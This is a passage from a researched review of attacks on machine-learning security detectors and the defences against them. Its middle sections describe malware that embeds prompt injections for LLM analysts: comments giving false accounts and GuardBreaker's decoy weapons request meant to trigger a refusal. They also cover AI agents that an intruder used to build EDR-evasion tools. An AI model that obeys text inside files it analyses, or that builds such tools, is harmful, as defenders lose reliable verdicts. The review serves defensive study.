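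The three networks made mostly the same errors even without an attacker. Each missed between 4.6% and 4.8% of malicious flows. The ensemble classified a flow as benign only if all three networks did. If their errors had been independent, it would have missed about 0.01% of malicious flows, but it missed 4.6%.

The researchers then ran five label-only attacks on 50,000 malicious flows. The attacks could change 22 measurements of a flow's timing and traffic volume, within limits meant to preserve its function. They altered only these numbers, not actual packets. Success rates are shares of all 50,000 flows, including those the detectors would have missed without an attack. The table shows the average success rate across the five attacks for detectors that only had to separate malicious from benign traffic.

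| Defence | Average of the three single networks | Ensemble of all three |
|---|---|---|
| No further defence | 26.9% | 11.0% |
| Adversarial training | 18.9% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial training and query detection | 4.7% | 4.6% |

Combining the networks cut the attacks' success by more than half. The false positive rate rose from about 0.6% to 0.7%, judging by the published precision and detection rates. The benefit was limited because between 22% and 70% of the altered flows that evaded one network also evaded another.

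For the second defence, Zhang and colleagues used ensemble adversarial training, a method from image recognition that trains a model on attacks against other models. They used white-box attacks on all three of their networks. Retraining made the single networks harder to evade but the ensemble slightly easier to evade. Of the altered flows that had evaded the original ensemble, 81.5% also evaded the retrained one. The ensemble's FPR rose to about 1.1%, which would mean about 4,000 extra false alarms per million benign flows.

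According to the paper's text, this training cut the average attack success rate to 5.78%. But its charts show a fall of 5.78 percentage points, to about 17% when the average includes the ensemble as well as the single networks.

The third defence looks for the repeated queries that a label-only attack needs. It compares each flow with recent flows from the same address and can block the address after about 200 very similar ones. This stopped most of the attacks, which averaged between about 360 and 95,000 queries per success. Most of the flows that still got through needed only one query, because the detectors had already misclassified the original traffic.

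The ensemble was hardly better than a single network when query detection was used. But query detection does little against an attacker who prepares a flow on a surrogate model and sends only the finished version to the detector.

### Fifteen detectors and one surrogate

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested this kind of attacker on 6.3 million flows from a collection that merges several public datasets and covers twenty kinds of malicious traffic. Eight attack algorithms altered malicious flows until a neural network, the surrogate, misclassified them. Alatawi then gave the altered flows to fourteen other detectors.

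The table shows how many ordinary malicious flows each detector caught and how many altered ones it classified as normal. The last column is calculated from the published detection rates and test-set sizes, and rounding could put an entry off by one or two percentage points.

| Detector | Ordinary malicious flows caught | Altered flows that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 98% | 25% |
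| Multilayer perceptron (a second neural network) | 91% | 32% |
| Linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent | 82% | 37% |
| Gradient-boosted decision trees | 94% | 44% |
| AdaBoost (boosted decision trees) | 93% | 45% |
| Logistic regression | 78% | 45% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 97% | 52% |
| Naive Bayes | 54% | 59% |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 97% | 63% |
| Single decision tree | 97% | 63% |
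| Extra trees | 97% | 65% |
| Random forest | 97% | 71% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43% | 72% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 97% | 80% |
| Surrogate neural network | 92% | 82% |

Six of the detectors caught 97% of unaltered malicious flows but missed between 52% and 80% of altered ones. The attacks account for only some of the misses in the last column. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, missed 57% of unaltered malicious flows.

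The detectors also had different false-positive rates, which makes the comparison less fair. LightGBM's published scores imply that it flagged about 6% of normal flows, compared with about 1% for the random forest, so LightGBM's lead may be partly due to a looser threshold. The multilayer perceptron came second with a false-positive rate of only about 1%, which is arguably a better result.

### Plain ensembles

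Alatawi built ensembles from nine of the detectors that did best on ordinary traffic, combining the detectors' outputs in three ways. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote, 55% against an average of the models' probabilities, and 52% against an extra model trained to combine their outputs.

The nine members averaged about 55% when tested alone, so combining them gained almost nothing. LightGBM, one of the nine, let through only 25% of the altered flows on its own.

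The ensemble members had little variety. Seven of the nine used decision trees, and one was the surrogate itself, which the attacks had been designed to fool. The ensembles also amplified the majority's behaviour, as in the example with three models. The three attacks that transferred best had median success rates between 82% and 88% against the individual detectors, and one of them, PGD, reached 98% against the ensembles. Two attacks that transferred poorly succeeded only 13% and 9% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the algorithm would choose PGD.

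### From 0.41 to 0.03

Alatawi next retrained the individual detectors on altered flows from all eight attacks, which reduced the attacks' average success rate to 25%. LightGBM was the best of the retrained detectors. An ensemble of many LightGBM models, trained on the same kind of data, reduced the average to 3%.

The abstract describes this as a fall from 0.41 to 0.03, but the results section gives the starting point as 0.56, which matches the detection rates in the table. The fall is large either way, but most of it probably came from adversarial training and the choice of LightGBM, and little from combining models.

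The study's own summary score supports this reading. The Robustness Index (RI) combines balanced accuracy (BA), which is the average detection rate over all classes, with F1 and ASR:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{\text{BA} + F_1 - \text{ASR} + 1}{3}.$$

The ensemble had a BA and an F1 of 0.98, an ASR of 0.03 and an RI of 0.98. A single retrained LightGBM model already had an RI of 0.95, so its ASR was at most about 0.16, the value it would have if its BA and F1 were perfect. The ensemble improved on this model, but by much less than the comparison with 0.41 or 0.56 suggests.

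The ensemble's 3% average comes entirely from one of the eight attacks, which estimates a model's gradients from its outputs and succeeded 27% of the time. The other seven never succeeded.

Alatawi trained and tested the ensemble on the same eight attacks, all built on the same surrogate with the same settings. A second model in the study identified, with 97% accuracy, which of the eight had altered a flow, so the attacks evidently leave recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned to detect these traces rather than malicious traffic in any disguise. If so, a new attack that left different traces could succeed much more often.

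The attacks also changed feature values without producing packets. Alatawi describes the study as an analysis of features and leaves attacks that obey network protocols to future work. Many of the altered flows may be impossible to send, as in the tests by Grini and colleagues. If so, the high success rates against undefended detectors are less alarming, but the ensemble was trained partly on traffic that would never occur on a real network.

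Finally, the altered flows were designed to fool an undefended neural network, not the finished ensemble. An attacker who expected an adversarially trained ensemble could train one as a surrogate and design flows to fool it. In the Android experiments, attackers who trained against the hardened detectors succeeded far more often than those who kept their old strategies.

### Earlier gains that shrank

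Many defences for image recognition looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined three defences that each combined several weaker ones. An attacker who knew the whole defence fooled all three on every image tested.

One ensemble combined three independent detectors of adversarial images and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average change of length 0.11, and fooling it together with all three detectors took 0.18, which was still too small for a person to notice. The ensemble added so little partly because attacks transferred between detectors, with images built to evade one detector evading another between 18% and 96% of the time.

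Another combination compared the classifier's answers on an image and on simplified copies of it. Its developers reported 99.74% accuracy at telling adversarial images from normal ones, but against attacks that took no account of the defence. On colour photographs, He and colleagues needed a smaller change to fool the whole combination than to fool its strongest part. If an attack has to fool every part, the combination cannot be easier to fool than one of them, so the smaller change probably reflects a better search. Even so, combining the parts added no measurable protection.

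Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that a model trained on one-step attacks against itself can learn to weaken those attacks without becoming robust. Its loss becomes sharply curved around each image, so the slope at that point is no longer a reliable guide to how an attacker should change the image. Ensemble adversarial training avoids this problem by using attacks made against other models, which the model in training cannot influence. Zhang and colleagues later applied the method to networks.

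The table gives error rates for one image classifier, including its ordinary mistakes.

| Training | No attack | One-step white-box attack | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step attacks on itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Attacks on itself and three other models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The failure shows in the middle row, where the transferred attack did better than the white-box attack, even though an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without it. A slight change to the white-box attack raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%.

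Training on other models' attacks reduced transfer but did not protect against white-box attacks that take many steps, and it slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tramèr and colleagues also proved a limited guarantee against future black-box attackers, which holds only if those attackers are not "much stronger", on average, than the attacks used in training. A defender cannot know in advance whether this condition will hold.

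Averaging over attacks can mislead. In a 2017 contest, the winning defence classified an average of 95.3% of adversarial images correctly across all attacks, but only 11.8% under some of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting an input as lost if any attack succeeds on it. For example, if two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who can use both always succeeds. By this standard, attacks on Alatawi's ensemble have a success rate of at least 27%, not 3%.

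Even defenders who tested against adaptive attackers often used attacks that were too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same persistent cycle, in which defences are proposed and then broken, although adversarial training has held up better than most.

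Network traffic is harder to alter than images, so a defence that failed on images might do better on traffic. But the errors in testing could occur in any field, and Alatawi did not test the ensemble against an attacker who adapted to it.

### Weighting models by the suspected attack

The result of a vote doesn't show whether the models disagreed. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) treats disagreement as a sign that someone may have altered the flow. Its system uses six models: a decision tree, a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees, logistic regression and a neural network. It calculates a suspicion score from how much the models disagree, their combined uncertainty, and how far the flow is from normal traffic.

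If the score is high, the system predicts which of two broad kinds of attack is under way and gives more weight to the models that did well against that kind. Each weight is proportional to the cube of the model's accuracy. For example, if two models were right 90% and 60% of the time, the cubes are 0.729 and 0.216, so the better model gets 77% of the weight.

Across seven attacks on feature values, AMDS classified an average of 84.8% of flows correctly, compared with 80.3% for an adversarially trained ensemble of the same six models and 80.9% for one with ordinary training. The gain over the adversarially trained ensemble came from two attacks that shifted or added noise to every feature, where AMDS classified 69.5% of flows correctly and the ensemble 51.2%. On the other five attacks, AMDS was slightly less accurate, at 91.0% against 92.0%.

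AMDS was also less accurate on unaltered traffic, at 96.3% compared with 99.3% for the adversarially trained ensemble, so it made about five times as many errors. The researchers set the suspicion threshold for a false-positive rate of 10%, which is far too high for an operator who wants to investigate every flag. On a second dataset, AMDS was no better than an ordinary ensemble, with 52.7% accuracy compared with 52.9%.

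Olukola and Rahimi, unlike Alatawi, tested their defence against attackers who knew its design and tried to lower the suspicion score. The stronger of two such attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and left AMDS with 94.4% accuracy. But the same attack left the ordinary ensemble with 95.8% accuracy, so it hardly threatened a system without the new defence.

Neither attack lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest it may be hard to reduce disagreement, uncertainty and abnormality at once while still causing a wrong answer, but a weak search would produce the same result. The score also flagged only 3.1% of the flows from the stronger attack, so it cannot have contributed much to the system's accuracy in that test. Olukola and Rahimi caution that tests with two attacks do not guarantee robustness and that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

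## GuardBreaker and other malware written to mislead AI analysts

The detectors compared so far turn a file or a network flow into numbers and compute a score from them. Security teams now also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read suspicious code and explain what it does. Some malware authors have responded by adding text to their files for these models to read. A prominent example is GuardBreaker, a technique the security company ESET described in 2026. Such techniques target the defender's AI, which distinguishes them from the use of AI to write malware.

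### How language models read malware

Malware often reaches analysts as a compiled program, which is very hard to read. A decompiler can turn it back into approximate source code, which an analyst then reads function by function. Check Point Research, part of a security company that has tried generative AI for this work, considers such reading the most reliable method for difficult malware, but repeating it by hand for each new version is slow.

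Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes several ways analysts were using LLMs by mid-2025. Some tools sent decompiled code to a model and returned an explanation within seconds. Others connected a model to the analysis software so that it could take part in the whole investigation, and a few of these also let it run commands on a computer. LLMs also help with alerts, for example by reading logs and judging which alerts need a person's attention. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reported testing 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting for security work. It found no clear winner, and higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker answers or none.

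A computer that runs a script skips the comments, which are notes for programmers. An LLM that analyses the script receives the whole file, including the comments, in one sequence of text with the analyst's question, and any part of that sequence can influence its answer. Developers train models to give more weight to the analyst's part, but nothing in the model strictly enforces that priority. A sentence in the file that looks like an instruction can therefore affect the answer as if the analyst had written it, which is called prompt injection. If the model only gives a verdict, the worst result is a wrong verdict, but a model that can run commands could do more damage.

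### The first reports

In June 2025, Check Point Research published the first reported case of malware containing a prompt injection. Someone in the Netherlands had anonymously uploaded the program, which its author named Skynet, to VirusTotal earlier that month. It contained text meant to distract a model from its task and get it to declare the file clean. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion* adds that the model flagged the file as malicious and mentioned the attempted injection.

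Skynet seems to have been a prototype. It set up resources that it never used, and it printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. The researchers thought its text for misleading AI analysts was badly written and probably far from working. The text failed twice, on models that OpenAI has since replaced, which is weak evidence about what a more careful author could achieve.

Cisco Talos identifies a different program, FRUITSHELL, as the first of its kind. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes it as a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top gives a false account of what the script does. Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers were using FRUITSHELL in practice. Over the 15 months after it first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine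 other scripts from at least four actors, and none of those scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL.

Such copying isn't evidence that the comment works, because attackers have little reason to first test something that takes almost no effort to add and doesn't change how the script runs. Defenders can also find exact copies by searching for the wording.

### GuardBreaker

ESET found GuardBreaker in a script used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), published in September, links the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The script was a VBScript file, which Windows can run directly, and was written to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program unique to this group that delivers further malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* reports that the group usually targets the transport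 and energy sectors. The group is also known to pass suitable targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

The script contained a comment with an unrelated decoy request about nuclear weapons. LLM developers train their models to decline such requests, and ESET concluded that the attackers wanted a model analysing the script to refuse the task before it reached the malicious code. GuardBreaker's comment would succeed if the model gave no verdict, whereas FRUITSHELL's was meant to produce a false one.

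Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on how the software around the model handles it. If a scanner blocks a file only when the LLM answers "malicious", a refusal lets the file through, even though the model never judged it to be safe. If the scanner instead holds every file without a clear verdict, the comment that caused the refusal draws attention to the script.

Public reports name no model or security product that GuardBreaker bypassed, according to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026). The script does show an intent to mislead AI analysts. ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected AI among the target's defences, and notes that the group's other malware checked whether well-known analysis tools were running. ESET's reading is plausible, but the attackers may have added the comment as an easy precaution without knowing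 anything about the target's defences.

Others had tried this before UAC-0099. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (June 2026) described spyware that carried text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently for the same purpose. ESET also mentions malicious software packages, planted where programmers would download them, that contained text aimed at AI scanners. In one campaign, the text was meant to get the package reported as clean. Another package contained a huge amount of filler, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can process at once.

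### The Talos survey

Fetterman's October 2026 report for Cisco Talos covers 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. They belong to four families, FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Talos classes them all as "AI-analysis evasion", its term for malware that contains natural-language text intended to influence automated analysis.

The simplest techniques are comments like FRUITSHELL's, which address any AI that reads the file. A more specialised technique is what Talos calls "template spraying", which is text designed to mislead particular LLMs. Some quite advanced scripts reuse FRUITSHELL's basic comment, so the text isn't always as sophisticated as the malware. MANTLEMAZE combines its text with a more conventional attack. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) explains that it can disable EDR software by exploiting flawed drivers, which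 run with the highest privileges on a computer.

Talos found only 84 samples in 19 months, but it did not sample malware at random, so the figure doesn't show how common the technique is. According to *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), Talos searches information about files, such as text extracted from them and records of their behaviour, with up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysts. The count could miss malware whose text is worded unexpectedly or doesn't appear in the information searched.

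In the survey's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Cadieux's summary for the Talos newsletter gives that figure for the techniques in general, but Fetterman's wording implies that most of them did worse. Several attacks on numerical classifiers succeeded more than 90% of the time, but those attackers could often adapt their changes to a model or query it repeatedly. The Talos figure measures text that criminals had already written, possibly without testing it on any model, so it is weak evidence of the worst case.

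### Meaning in place of statistics

Among the attacks on numerical classifiers, the 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus is the closest parallel to malware written to mislead AI analysts. In both cases, the attacker adds material that changes the model's verdict but doesn't affect what the malware does. The defender can't simply trust the input, since the attacker wrote it.

The traits that misled Cylance's model worked through a statistical association, and finding them took close study of the model. Misleading text works through its meaning instead, so anyone who can write a sentence can attempt it without a surrogate model, gradients or queries.

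Keeping the malware working is also much easier than in the attacks on Android and network detectors, because a comment can't break a script.

People can understand injected text, which makes it easier to spot than small changes in features usually are. Pierazzi and colleagues ask whether an altered program would look plausible to a person who inspects it, and GuardBreaker's script would fail that test at once. The text can also backfire, as it did in Check Point's test, where the model reported the injection as another suspicious fact about the file. Adding benign traits normally lowers a classifier's score or leaves it unchanged.

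The Cylance bypass exploited a bias that the model had learned by mistake and that the company wanted to remove. GuardBreaker instead exploits a model's refusal to help with weapons, which LLM developers want to keep. Retraining a model to refuse less often might therefore solve the analyst's problem but create a worse one, by making the model more willing to help other users with weapons.

### Treating the file as evidence

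Fetterman's main advice is to build analysis systems that always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. The simplest way to try this is to tell the model to ignore any commands in the file, but that still relies on the model to distinguish evidence from instructions, which it does unreliably.

*ALIBI* (2026) provides some evidence on how well such defences work, though for the related task of finding security flaws in source code. It tested four LLM-based systems against misleading comments that an attacker could improve using the systems' answers. Defences that only changed the model's instructions gave limited protection. Designing the system to isolate the model from untrusted text, or removing comments before the code reached the model, helped substantially.

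Removing comments offers a guarantee similar to that of monotonic classifiers, because a comment that the model never receives can't change its verdict, however it is worded. This doesn't help with compiled programs, which have no comments. Skynet's text was stored as data inside the program, and analysts can't discard all such text because it may include the web addresses that the malware contacts or the names of files it steals.

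Defenders can also search for the misleading text and treat it as a warning sign. Fetterman argues that it must always be in plain text and is therefore always detectable. It must be readable by the time it reaches the model, but it is harder to recognise than Fetterman's argument suggests, because the same idea can be worded in many ways. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) tested a filter that screens text from compiled programs. According to the summary in *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), the filter caught all 20 attacks in lists of text extracted from the programs, but only 15 of 24 in decompiled functions. Attacks adapted to the filter evaded it in 13 of 20 cases.

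Those tests were small, but they show the same pattern as many defences for numerical classifiers, which did well until someone designed an attack against them. A filter is still useful against text that attackers copy from each other, such as FRUITSHELL's comment. It also has to allow for harmless software that contains instructions for an AI it uses. Talos's own system first checks a file for signs of AI, then looks for suspicious behaviour before assigning the file to a malware family.

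### When the model refuses

A refusal is easier to detect than a false verdict, because software can check whether the answer contains a verdict. BugsToday advises operators to escalate any file that an automated system refuses to process, and never to count the refusal as approval. Cisco Talos also wants refusals flagged for a person to examine. Escalating refusals would defeat GuardBreaker's apparent purpose even if the model refused every time.

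It would also create work. Suppose an LLM examines 10,000 suspicious files a day and refuses 1% of them, mostly because ordinary malware analysis resembles a request for help with hacking. Human analysts would then receive 100 files a day, already more than an average company can review. Talos warns that the delay may give an attacker time to finish, and ESET expects some attackers could try to trigger human review for that reason. A second model with different safeguards could examine the refused files first.

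The Talos newsletter goes further, arguing that security teams should set their own limits on what a model will discuss and be able to lift some of them temporarily. That would make refusals rarer, but it wouldn't help against text like FRUITSHELL's, which is meant to produce a false verdict and doesn't depend on the model's safeguards.

The remaining defence is to combine the LLM with analysis that doesn't read the text. Suppose misleading text gets 35% of malicious files past an LLM that would otherwise catch them all, and a second detector, which monitors what programs do when they run, misses 30% of malicious files. If the errors are independent and either system can block a file, only 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% get past both. Independence is more plausible here than for ensembles of similar models, because a comment has no effect on a program's behaviour. Independence still isn't guaranteed,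 since malware such as MANTLEMAZE also attacks the software that monitors behaviour.

Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, made a similar case to Help Net Security. He recommended backing AI with several other methods, including behavioural analysis and human expertise, and said some of these could be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. ESET sells layered security products and Cisco also sells security products, so both benefit if customers take the threat seriously. Neither has published a test of how much a layered system reduces the success of misleading text. They have stronger evidence that attackers are trying the technique, because they found actual files that use it. Talos has published identifiers that let other researchers find the files in its survey.

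## Evasion seen outside the laboratory, and the dispute over who is ahead

ESET and Cisco Talos found real files written to mislead AI analysts, but neither named a working defence that such a file had defeated. People who disagree about whether attackers or defenders are ahead are often making different claims. One is that an attacker can evade a particular model, which laboratory studies have shown many times. Another is that real attackers do evade such models. The strongest is that the whole defence fails, letting an intruder steal data or do damage before anyone intervenes. Evidence for the first two claims doesn't establish the third.

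### The case that attackers use simpler means

Apruzzese, Anderson and four colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals rarely need the methods researchers study. Two of the six, Hyrum Anderson and Fabio Pierazzi, had done much of that research themselves, and others worked at Meta and Norton.

They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. "Evasion" matched two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" matched six. These low counts are weak evidence that evasion is rare, because a company whose detector misses an attack may never learn why and has little reason to publish the failure.

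The researchers also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which uses several image classifiers. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. The changes they saw were crude, and phishers had used some of them for decades. None appeared to have been calculated using a model.

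The researchers conceded that nobody can be certain how a page was made without asking its author. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it omits any page that fooled the detector completely, since that page would have received a confident benign score and never reached the analysts. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, their last slide on whether real attackers compute gradients read "We cannot prove it (yet)."

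In their account of Facebook's spam defences, the content classifier, the kind of model researchers usually attack, is the last of four layers. The other three, which many papers leave out, look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and abnormal behaviour. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response on another day. An attacker who needs thousands of quick queries would struggle against such a system, but it might do less to stop an attack like REPLICANT, which averaged about seven queries per app against Android detectors.

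The number of queries, the usual measure of an attack's efficiency, was a poor guide to the human work involved in the phishing track of the 2021 evasion contest. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished after 42 days. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' effort, because they deliberately waited to see how others did.

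Cost is central to the argument. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

The argument that criminals will prefer crude tricks to attacks tailored to the model depends on prices that can change. Suppose a crude trick costs $1 per attempt and works 10% of the time, while a tailored attack costs $50 and works 90% of the time. Each success then costs $10 with the crude trick and about $56 with the tailored attack, so a criminal would choose the crude trick. If automation cut the cost of a tailored attempt to $5, each success would cost less than $6, and the criminal would choose the tailored attack.

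In a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the optimisation in an attack was less expensive than building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them.

Researchers had paid little attention to such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of those costs included people's time. About 63% of the papers used images, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% experimented on real systems.

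### Replies, and a counter-example from Gmail

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) goes further, arguing that attacks on network detectors are impractical, especially when operators keep retraining the model. The Android results give some reason for doubt, because attackers still succeeded about 90% of the time or more when the model received only ordinary monthly updates. But those attackers did not face a network detector.

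*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients, that operators don't design their detectors to answer outsiders' queries, and that network features constrain one another. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. But it also describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. Han and colleagues got 63% of packets from the Mirai botnet past Kitsune with random changes, so a weak detector may be vulnerable even to attackers who can't compute gradients.

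*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real-world cases, mostly from a list kept by the American research organisation MITRE. Academics carried out some of them without malicious intent. In other cases, a real attacker would have had no motive, or the defender could have reduced the risk without changing the model, for instance by restricting who could use its predictions.

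The best counter-example among these studies is an attack on Gmail. Gmail's malware defences include Magika, a neural network that identifies each file's type so that the file can be sent to a suitable scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) made Magika misidentify malicious files in 90% of cases by changing just 13 bytes. They had full knowledge of the model because Google had published the same version that Gmail was using. They also showed that some of the altered files could get through Gmail's entire pipeline.

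The 90% figure applies to Magika, and the test of the whole pipeline was only a proof of concept. A misidentified file still has to get past signatures and whatever scanner it reaches. But the attacker doesn't have to fool the most sophisticated scanner, because the file may never reach it. A layered system can therefore be weaker than its best scanner if one model decides which scanners examine a file.

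Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they helped the company deploy a defence. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The two results assume different knowledge, however. The attacker had the original model's exact parameters, while the defence relies on keeping some information secret. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to attack that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, rather than to make attacks impossible.

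They had Gmail's permission and sent no malware to other users, so the study shows that a deployed model was vulnerable but not that criminals had exploited it. Nasr and colleagues agree that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm.

### Malware that calls on AI models

Attackers can also use AI while their malware runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes five malware families that use AI in new ways.

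| Family | Use of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Carries text meant to mislead AI security tools | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks a language model for commands that collect documents and system information | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Meant to have a language model rewrite its code | Experimental |
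| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware that has a language model write scripts as it runs | Experimental |

A Russian state-backed group used the malware PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model during a live operation. The model generated commands that the malware's developers could have written into the program. Google did not report measuring whether this made PROMPTSTEAL harder to detect.

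PROMPTFLUX is more relevant to evasion because its author wanted it to rewrite its own code repeatedly, which would make it hard to match with signatures. But the author had disabled the self-rewriting function in the version that Google described in most detail, and the malware could not yet compromise a device or network. Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's February update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reports that attackers were increasingly using AI to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware development. This does not show how often the resulting malware gets past a detector.

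### What 12 of 405 can show

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how much AI-linked malware reaches the company's customers. Of the 405 samples covered in its report *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), only 12 (3%) appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products raised alerts for all 12. Most of the others were research code, samples that organisations used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with AI branding.

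The count is useful evidence that public malware collections exaggerate the threat. A researcher who uploads a demonstration adds a sample to VirusTotal without attacking anyone. But the 3% is a share of samples, not attacks. One of the 12, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations and produced over 9,600 alerts.

Unit 42 also defined "AI-linked" very broadly. Its dataset includes programs that merely had the name of an AI product in their filename. At least eight of the 12 samples on customers' computers had a closer connection to AI, since they belonged to FunkSec, a ransomware family that researchers think its authors partly wrote with a language model. (The report's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of the 12 files has eight.)

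The largest gap is malware that nobody recognised. Unit 42 collected its samples from its own analysis system, VirusTotal and published research, so its dataset could include only malware that someone had noticed. Suppose 100 AI-written programs reach customers and defenders notice 60. Researchers who collect only those 60 could find that the defence caught every sample, although it missed the other 40 programs.

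The perfect result on the 12 is not entirely circular. Unit 42 recorded a file's presence on a computer separately from any alert about it, so the search could in principle have found one of the 405 files on a computer that had raised no alarm. However, the search looked for exact copies, so it would have missed a file if a criminal had changed a single byte.

Twelve samples is also a small test. A product with a 78% chance of catching each sample would still catch all 12 about one time in 20. That calculation assumes the samples are independent, but they came from only five families. If a product catches either all or none of a family's samples, one with a 55% chance of catching each family would have the same chance of a perfect result.

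The endpoint data covers December 2024 to June 2025, so it was already more than a year old when Unit 42 published it. It comes from only one company's customers and doesn't cover attackers' use of the more capable models released since then. Unit 42 may still be right that AI changes how criminals write malware and not how the malware behaves when it runs, but 12 old samples can't establish this.

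Arctic Wolf, another security company, reports that 39% of the AI-assisted samples it analysed went undetected by every signature-based antivirus product at the time it collected them. This is compatible with Unit 42's result, because a newly written program can lack a known signature and still behave suspiciously. The fake recipe app, for example, at first looked legitimate because it had a valid digital signature, but Palo Alto Networks' product blocked it after checking its behaviour and analysing it on the company's servers. Arctic Wolf also linked only 1.4% of AI-assisted malware to known targeted attacks or attackers.

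### A criminal's test laboratory

In a 2025 demonstration, the output of a small language model evaded Microsoft's endpoint product about 8% of the time.

A case from May 2026 is stronger evidence of what criminals do. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who ran a software development operation inside a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents wrote malware and tested it against endpoint products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, recording each result and using it to improve the next version. They produced nearly 80 software modules and more than 70 evasion techniques. The operator later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data.

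This attacker didn't need gradients. Testing against copies of the products gave the same kind of feedback that black-box attacks use in research, and the agents did the repetitive work. The result is close to what Berlin had described as the expensive part, a tool that can produce many different attacks. If AI agents make such a tool cheap, the economic argument of Apruzzese and colleagues weakens, even if their title remains true.

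The number of techniques is a poor measure of how well they worked. According to *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds*, a news report, the operator claimed in the records that success rates were rising, but the investigators found no evidence to support this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* adds that the laboratory was discovered because malicious files in its test folder set off alerts, and that people remained involved in the work. The operation was therefore a serious attempt at evasion, but a detector caught at least some of the files.

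Sophos calls the case one of the first provable demonstrations of attackers using AI to drive their operations. Its earlier *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, reports only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker, a faked video that the intended victim reported before any harm was done. Sophos found that AI had so far brought attackers mainly speed and volume, and named the coordination of attacks as an obvious next use.

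### How long intruders go unnoticed

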